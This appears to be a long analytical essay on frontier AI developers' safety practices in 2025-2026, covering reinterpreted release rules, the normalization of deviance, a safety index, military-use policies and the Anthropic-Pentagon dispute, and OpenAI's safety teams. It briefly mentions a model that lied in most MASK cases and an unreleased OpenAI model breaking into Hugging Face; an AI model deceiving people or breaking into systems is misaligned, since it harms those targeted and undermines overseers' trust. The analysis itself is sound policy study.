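Outsiders can check the date on a system card but seldom how long the testers worked. In April 2025, journalists reported that OpenAI was cutting the time it spent on safety tests. In response, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said companies seemed to be "cutting more and more corners on safety", according to CyberScoop. Reports of shortened testing usually come from unnamed insiders, and they deserve less weight than the dated lapses. Even a drastic cut would not break the White House or Seoul promises, because neither sets a minimum testing time.

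At Britain's Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK institute test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had yet to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, the ministry replied that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

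OpenAI did announce one reduction in testing. In April 2025 it stopped testing models before release for persuasion risks, including their use in election propaganda. It said it would instead look for influence campaigns among its users and apply stricter licensing terms. Because OpenAI announced the change and gave a reason, critics could dispute it.

### How practice can decay under an unchanged rule

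Most disputes in the following months were about rules the companies had written themselves. In August 2025 xAI adopted a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied in half or more of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied in 71.9% of cases. xAI argued, according to Model Republic, that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, but the framework contained no such exception.

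In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cyberattacks. Its Preparedness Framework seemed to require that models with this rating have safeguards against pursuing aims of their own. On page 29 of the safety report, OpenAI conceded that its measures might not appear to meet this requirement. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant only for models that could also act alone over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Adler both found no ambiguity in the framework.

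The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the tests of Gemini 3 Pro applied because Deep Think ran on that model, and later said that Google had done additional tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such policies, suspects from the timing that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, but Google has not confirmed this.

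In each of these cases, the company kept its rule but decided that some term in it (a frontier model, a release, a performance increase, a High rating) did not cover the product it wanted to ship. Comparing the written policies from one year to the next would not reveal these decisions. Most of the interpretations are at least arguable, but they all favored an earlier launch, and each gives the company's staff a precedent to cite next time.

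### The Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA, which she called the normalization of deviance. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The seals were not meant to erode, but after several flights engineers found that some had, and they recorded the damage openly. NASA took the shuttle's safe return as a sign that some erosion was tolerable. This set a precedent for accepting damaged seals when they turned up again, and each safe flight made the next approval easier.

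The burden of proof shifted at the same time. Engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but by January 1986, after several delays to the launch, anyone who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe. On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching Challenger the next morning because they feared that the O-rings would fail in the below-freezing temperatures forecast. They could not prove it, and managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

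A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Challenger disaster happened on the 25th shuttle mission. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance (0.96^24) of the first 24 all succeeding, so NASA's record did not rule out a risk that high. The earlier flights were also a poor guide to a launch in freezing weather. Past AI releases have the same weakness as evidence, because a new model may be able to do things that its predecessors could not.

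In Vaughan's account, the managers held the required reviews and believed that the launch was safe, unlike the company in the usual story, which knowingly risks lives. If she is right, adding another required review will not help much, because people can complete it and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### How well the theory fits AI

Emilio Barkett and three co-authors apply Vaughan's theory to AI developers in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They compare the Challenger disaster with the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They identify four mechanisms in these cases and argue that all four now operate at AI companies, though their evidence is much better for some than for others.

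Production pressure makes safety work look like delay. Few people doubt that AI companies feel this pressure, and Karnofsky describes first-hand the pressure to find Anthropic's models safe. Barkett and colleagues go further and claim that the burden of proof has shifted as it did at NASA. They cite a game-theory model, a legal analysis, a book from 2014 and a paper on the rhetoric of AI races. These are works of theory and argument, and a record of how a company decided on a release would be far more persuasive.

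False assurance from prior success is the mistake NASA made when it treated its safe flights as evidence of safety. The paper's examples are the general history of benchmarks that failed to detect bad behavior and the break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model. But OpenAI began to rewrite its safety rules after the break-in, which is the opposite of how NASA responded to a damaged seal. A clearer example would be a developer that skipped a test because its last model had caused no harm. Google's first answer about Deep Think comes fairly close, although it relied on tests of an earlier model, not just the absence of accidents. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommends an essay by Johann Rehberger on software vendors outside the frontier companies that let AI systems act without human checks because "it worked last time". Rehberger also makes an argument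 and does not measure how common this is.

Structural secrecy means that the division of labor keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. At Three Mile Island, operators had become used to handling odd readings informally instead of reporting them. For AI, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who resigned and publicly complained that their companies put products first. The resignations and complaints are good evidence that the researchers lost arguments about priorities, but weak evidence of structural secrecy, because an executive who overrules a warning has heard it.

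The case for the last mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, is the best documented. Boeing employees acting on behalf of the US aviation regulator did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. AI developers similarly write their own thresholds, run their own tests and judge the results. But "erosion" is misleading in AI, because the industry never had a strong regulator to lose. Government institutes now test some models before release, so outside oversight may have grown from almost nothing.

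The paper covers three disasters chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so it cannot show how often this kind of drift ends in disaster. It also concedes that "consistency is not proof", since a company that was learning from experience would revise its policies too. It suggests checking whether revisions follow new safety findings, which would point to learning, or competitors' moves, which would point to normalization. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex does not look like learning by this test, because the company cited the wording of its rule and no new finding about the risk. But no public evidence ties the decision to a particular rival's move either.

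### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The broadest recent attempt to score developers' conduct is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the domains they knew best. They graded against fixed standards but could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score out of about four.

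| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 (score) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D | F |
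| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | F |

Anthropic also came first in the remaining two domains, with a B- in current harms and a B in governance. The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its table evidently rounds scores down, which makes OpenAI's 2.28 a C.

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if a model came near a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Testing had held up better. The three leading companies still had documented procedures for evaluating models, used outside testers and rewarded people who reported faults.

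Still, the panel found serious gaps in the tests. No company had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, on the flagship model under review. Almost none had an independent body check its evaluations, and developers paid some of the outside testers. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of its external tests relative to its own staff's use of a model, and it said the tests had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". The White House promise covers public releases, so a company can keep it while hundreds of employees use an untested model.

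The grades have limits, several of which the institute acknowledges. It relied largely on what companies choose to publish and could not verify their claims, so a secretive company with good safeguards may get the same grade as a careless one. The survey adds to this problem, because answering it gave the reviewers more to credit and participation is one of the 37 indicators. The five companies that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, took the top five places, though perhaps careful companies are also more willing to answer. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which measures a political position more than a safety practice.

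Comparisons with December are also less reliable because the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, on harmful incidents and on military work. A small drop such as OpenAI's may therefore not reflect worse conduct. Compliance with the Seoul promises is only one of ten indicators for information sharing, so readers cannot tell from the grade whether a company complied. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panelists share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies like itself that release their models' weights, which lets customers add the safety controls they need. That is a fair point about how customers use its models, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

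### Reports that have grown

xAI's reporting has expanded, which is evidence against a simple decline. The company published its first model card, for Grok 4, in August 2025, and it left out radiological and nuclear weapons. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported tests done before the release. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had sections on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. xAI had ignored the norm more openly than any other company and had now started to follow its outward form, though the index still gave its risk assessment a D-.

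OpenAI and Google have also widened their coverage. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, but its *GPT-5 System Card* includes an appendix with evaluations of other models in the GPT-5 family. Google added manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists dated cards even for minor products such as a music generator, updated in July 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks have multiplied and more organizations have adopted responsible AI policies, but that progress is uneven and slower than the spread of AI.

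The norm of publishing system cards has held. The cards did not become rarer after the lapses of 2025, and journalists, legislators and a competitor's employee complained about the missing ones. In Japan, by contrast, job cuts made further cuts easier. Social expectation may not be the only reason the norm has held, since laws in California and Europe now require much of this documentation, and the Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines.

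A developer can publish a longer report without making its tests stricter, and even while loosening its standard for release. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex shows both the value and the limits of disclosure. Critics could challenge the company's safeguards because OpenAI had disclosed that they might fall short, but by then the model was already on the market.

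## Bans on military use

OpenAI, Google and Meta each had a written rule against military or weapons work. All three loosened their rules between January 2024 and February 2025, before any government had publicly threatened them over the restrictions. Anthropic kept two narrower limits in 2026, and the US Defense Department stopped working with the company.

### How three companies loosened their rules

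Google's rule came out of a staff protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help select targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the company's work on it and several resigned, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. That June, Google published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

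OpenAI's written ban was broader. Its usage policy prohibited activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January 2024 OpenAI replaced this with a general rule against using its services to harm oneself or others. The new rule still listed developing or using weapons as an example of harm, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission. It was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with tools to secure open-source software. OpenAI's argument was reasonable, since the old wording would have excluded an army hospital, but the company could have kept the ban and added an exception for harmless work. The new rule left it unclear whether analysing intelligence for an air strike counted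 as harm.

Meta's terms for its Llama models, which anyone can download, banned their use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 Meta kept the general ban but made an exception for US agencies and contractors working on defence, arguing that America and its allies would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on Llama. Meta could not stop them, so its ban had mainly restrained users who were willing to obey it.

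Google removed its list of forbidden applications on 4 February 2025. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights, and does not mention weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it.

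Meta and Google justified the change by citing rivalry between countries, which had become a respectable argument in Washington. Neither argued that military AI had become less dangerous. The change also opened a market. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Contract documents that Biddle (2026) obtained for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describe prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting".

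Anthropic had loosened its terms too. By January 2026 its policy for defence users let them conduct offensive cyber operations and analyse foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

### Anthropic's refusal, day by day

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 it wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) uses emails and sworn statements to reconstruct most of what followed.

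On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract. Six days later Dario Amodei emailed Emil Michael, the official leading the talks, to explain that Anthropic's limits reflected how the models behave and fail, not a judgement on the military's expertise. An Anthropic executive had also strained relations by asking a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports said that the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software firm, about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

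On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Also on 24 February, Anthropic published the version of its safety policy that dropped its promise to pause.

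Anthropic refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Amodei also pointed out that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, since one implied that the company was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

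At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation about an hour later. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, Axios reported.

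OpenAI had been negotiating for longer than those few hours. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the government signed a document on 6 February about expanding OpenAI's 2025 contract. The text the Pentagon released included a clause requesting a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it got the clause removed. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI is right, a supplier could still refuse at least some of the Pentagon's terms.

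Between 28 February and 2 March, OpenAI published extracts from the agreement and then, after heavy criticism, stronger language on surveillance. Customers had begun to boycott ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. According to Nolan, chief executive Sam Altman apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei another draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here". That day the press published a leaked memo in which Amodei had called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Amodei apologized for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) and announced that Anthropic would sue. Anthropic filed cases in two courts on 9 March.

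### What OpenAI accepted

In April, Google also agreed to supply models for classified work, allowing their use for "any lawful government purpose" (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). The companies' terms differ in wording and in who controls the technical safeguards.

| | Limits Anthropic kept | OpenAI's terms after 2 March | Google's terms |
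|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Wide military use, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct weapons where law or department policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance |
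| Technical control | None after delivery | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards | Google adjusts its filters at the government's request |

OpenAI accepted much weaker wording on weapons than Anthropic wanted. Its clause forbids only what the law or the Department of War's own policy already forbids, and the department can change its policy. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text cites a dated directive on testing autonomous systems, but the phrase about human control has no date.

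OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards. It supplies the model only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. Cloud-only access would stop a drone that had lost its connection from using the model. It might not stop a connected system from using the model to choose targets, though OpenAI says its filters and staff would catch that.

OpenAI's surveillance terms are closer to Anthropic's. Amodei's main example was the government's power to buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, which AI could assemble into a profile of anyone. OpenAI's original wording did not clearly exclude this, but the addition of 2 March does by prohibiting deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Lawyers could still argue over "deliberate" and the opening qualifier "consistent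 with applicable laws". The department also told OpenAI that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

OpenAI claims that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's, and the court record partly supports this claim. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical means to enforce its usage policy on a model it had delivered. OpenAI can run and update filters that check for violations. But it has published only part of its contract, and Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Nolan that other provisions might undermine these assurances.

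The department's reasons for accepting limits from OpenAI after rejecting Anthropic's remain uncertain. OpenAI presented its limits largely as restatements of existing law, which let officials say that they had conceded nothing, while Anthropic wanted to prohibit some lawful uses. Michael also says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the company's lines. Officials may instead have wanted to make an example of a company that had criticized them.

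Google's terms are weaker still. Bullock thinks its statements on surveillance and weapons are not binding, and that Google would have to remove a technical safeguard that blocked a lawful use. But in February the company withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. Google apparently still distinguishes building a particular weapon from selling general access to a model, although a customer on a classified network could blur that distinction.

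On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about the agreements' guardrails. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of even the OpenAI version is still standard in the field.

### Two courts, two laws

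Anthropic needed two cases because the government had relied on two laws. The older law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier if "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California district court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims under this law and the Constitution. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press. Lin called the measures unlawful retaliation for speech. She found no legal basis for Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, but agreed that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

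A law from 2018 has a broader definition, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review its use. In April, during an active military conflict, that court refused to suspend the exclusion. It weighed interference with the war effort against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion, two to one.

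The majority's reasoning, which Bot Mutiny quotes at length, does not depend on Anthropic wishing anyone harm, because the 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Anthropic cannot remotely switch off a model it has delivered, but it shapes each new version through training, and the department cannot use old versions forever. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" referred to deception and subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice under the majority's reading.

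The logic of her warning seems right, whatever one thinks of the law. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its safeguards, so it too could stop a model from doing something the military wanted. The difference at present is that the department has accepted OpenAI's terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's judgment rejects the wider boycott. Further appeals could change either result.

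### Who should set the limits

The first argument for leaving military uses to elected governments is that they are accountable. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". Commanders also need to know before an operation that a tool will work, and they can't pause to negotiate with its maker. If every supplier applied its own ethics, the rules of war would differ depending on whose software the military used.

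Amodei agrees that the military, not a private company, makes operational decisions. He defends limits on broad categories of use that are set in advance, and the record contains no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop an operation. Michael's account of having to call for exceptions is the strongest evidence against the distinction between such limits and operational control, because needing the company's approval in the middle of a crisis would amount to giving it a veto.

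Anthropic's two limits need different defences. The case for the limit on weapons rests mostly on the model's reliability, which its developer is well placed to judge. Few people would call it undemocratic for an engine maker to refuse to certify an engine for temperatures at which it might fail. But the Pentagon also tests models itself, and may know more about what a mission requires.

The government's argument from democracy is stronger against the limit on surveillance, because that limit is about values. But Amodei argues that such surveillance is legal only because Congress has not caught up with the technology. If a supplier refuses in the meantime, Congress can still decide the question and the government can still buy elsewhere. This is a good reason to let suppliers refuse, but a weak reason to rely on them, since a new chief executive could reverse the policy. A statute would last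 longer and apply to every supplier.

A reader can fully agree that the government should decide how the military uses AI and still object to how it responded to Anthropic's refusal. Ending the contract would have protected the government's authority over military operations. Barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic added nothing to that authority and mainly made it more damaging to refuse.

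### A customer's power over a norm

In Oliver's terms, that penalty is political pressure, specifically a change in whom the companies depend on. Anthropic's 2025 contract was worth at most $200 million, but the company told the appeals court that cancellations following the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In the two-company example, a penalty for skipping tests made caution the better choice, whereas the Pentagon penalized caution and gave work to a company that offered a looser version of the same limits. Every other supplier could see both outcomes before signing.

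Google's position also changed because employees had lost power inside the company. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against its classified deal, later rising to about 1,000, compared with thousands in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had closed internal mailing lists and a social network they could use to organize. Management could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, just as earlier job cuts at other companies protected Japanese companies that cut jobs later.

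The theory fits the years before 2026 less well. OpenAI, Meta and Google loosened their rules when the government was offering contracts and before it had punished anyone, so the prospect of reward and the changed mood in Washington were apparently enough. The company that later faced by far the heaviest pressure kept its limits, so a company may keep a norm even when a customer makes that harder.

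Anthropic's refusal also brought it some support. Its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart afterward, according to Axios. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company, as did former service secretaries. Together with the boycott of ChatGPT, this suggests that many people still expected developers to refuse these two uses, even after developers had dropped their wider bans. Criticism led OpenAI to obtain stronger terms on surveillance within three days.

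Anthropic also had a product that the government wanted. By April the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and senior White House officials were discussing further collaboration with Amodei. A developer whose model the government could easily replace would have found it much harder to refuse.

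## Safety teams and the resources promised to them

Staff protests led Google to give up Project Maven in 2018, but a smaller protest failed to stop its classified deal in 2026. Safety practices also depend on employees for more routine work, such as running tests, writing system cards and telling executives when a model isn't ready. To do this work, employees need computing power, time and some standing in the company. OpenAI is the best-documented example, partly because it once promised its safety researchers a specific share of its resources.

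### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than any human. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute, or computing power, is mostly time on the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and it was the company's largest expense.

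The team never received anything close to that, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. It got a much smaller allocation from the regular budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, executives routinely refused. The team published some research, including a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. But after resigning in May 2024, Leike said under his own name that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", as Axios reported in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

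The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first and most of the 20% in the fourth year. Under the last reading, a team that had received 1% by May 2024 was still on schedule, and nobody could have proved a breach before the middle of 2027. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 5% after two.

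Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove chief executive Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and stopped working on the team. The rest of the team did not have enough influence to win arguments over chips. In Oliver's theory, this is political pressure. However, one source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, OpenAI had never properly funded its promise, even while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was there to defend it.

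Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said OpenAI would put much more effort into testing models under development than into theoretical methods for controlling future ones. This is a defensible practical reason, since researchers can learn more from a model that exists. But OpenAI gave it only after the team had gone, and it does not explain why executives had been refusing the team's requests for months.

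No other leading developer seems to have promised a fixed share of its computing power to safety research, so OpenAI broke its own commitment rather than an established norm. Breaking it probably made such promises less believable across the field.

### Where the later teams went

A second team, AGI Readiness, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. A month earlier, OpenAI had created the Mission Alignment team to promote its stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Mission Alignment had seven employees when OpenAI closed it in early 2026. OpenAI confirmed that it had given them other roles, as Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Mission Alignment was too small and its remit too broad to replace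 Superalignment, a large technical research team, though some reports call it Superalignment's successor.

The Preparedness team mattered more to OpenAI's written rules because it did work that the company's Preparedness Framework requires, assessing whether models could cause catastrophes and designing ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". OpenAI said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times, which has not withdrawn its story, had described a similar division of the work by subject, so the dispute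 is mainly about whether people in this arrangement still form a team.

The change followed a larger reorganization in July, when OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations and Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, left. Jain took over on an interim basis and reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety. In a memo that WIRED obtained, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly", which made safety work harder to coordinate. The memo is good evidence that the pace of releases put pressure on the safety staff. It does not show whether the merger relieved that pressure or gave the research leadership more control over people who might want to slow releases.

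Safety work can improve when it is spread across a company. As The Next Web points out, people may send warnings to a central team that files them and does nothing, while a biologist who works beside a model's engineers can raise a problem early. Karnofsky, for example, credits the success of Anthropic's biological safeguards to cooperation between many departments. But when the work is spread out, no single group may see all the risks or have the authority to stop a release. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch knew the seals well but could not stop the launch.

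OpenAI slowed its next model in early August, within weeks of the reported break-up, because the model seemed to be near the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI could therefore still show restraint, either through the new arrangement or perhaps because senior executives chose to. It has not said who made the decision.

### How a norm depends on people

A safety norm survives inside a company if enough people know why it exists, notice when someone breaks it, and can object without ruining their careers. Written rules help people understand why a norm exists, but they rarely record every reason. An engineer who knows that a test takes three weeks because a shorter one missed something will defend its length, but a new colleague who doesn't know this may see it only as a delay.

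Rapid hiring can dilute this knowledge even faster than departures. Suppose everyone at a company of 100 people remembers why it adopted a rule. If 15% of them leave each year and the company replaces them without growing, about 61% of the staff will remember after three years. If nobody leaves but the company doubles its staff every year, only 12.5% will. If both happen, about 8% will. Training could teach newcomers the reasons, but only if someone has time to do it.

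David Robinson's career at OpenAI suggests that the second and third cases are closer to conditions at a frontier developer. Robinson resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years, and wrote in The Atlantic that this put him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The safety teams' leaders have also changed quickly. Heidecke became head of safety systems in 2024 after Lilian Weng left, and had gone by the summer of 2026. Dylan Scandinaro had run Preparedness for about five months when the Financial Times reported the team's end. He now studies the implications of AI that improves itself.

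People who notice a breach must also be willing to report it. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back shares that former employees had already earned if they publicly criticized OpenAI or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was removing it. Even an unenforced clause can silence people, though, and some of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their shares. That June, current and former employees of frontier developers published a letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, calling for a right to warn the public about AI. According to Axios in *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee. California's safety law has since protected some AI employees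 who report serious dangers.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

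OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company insisted the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

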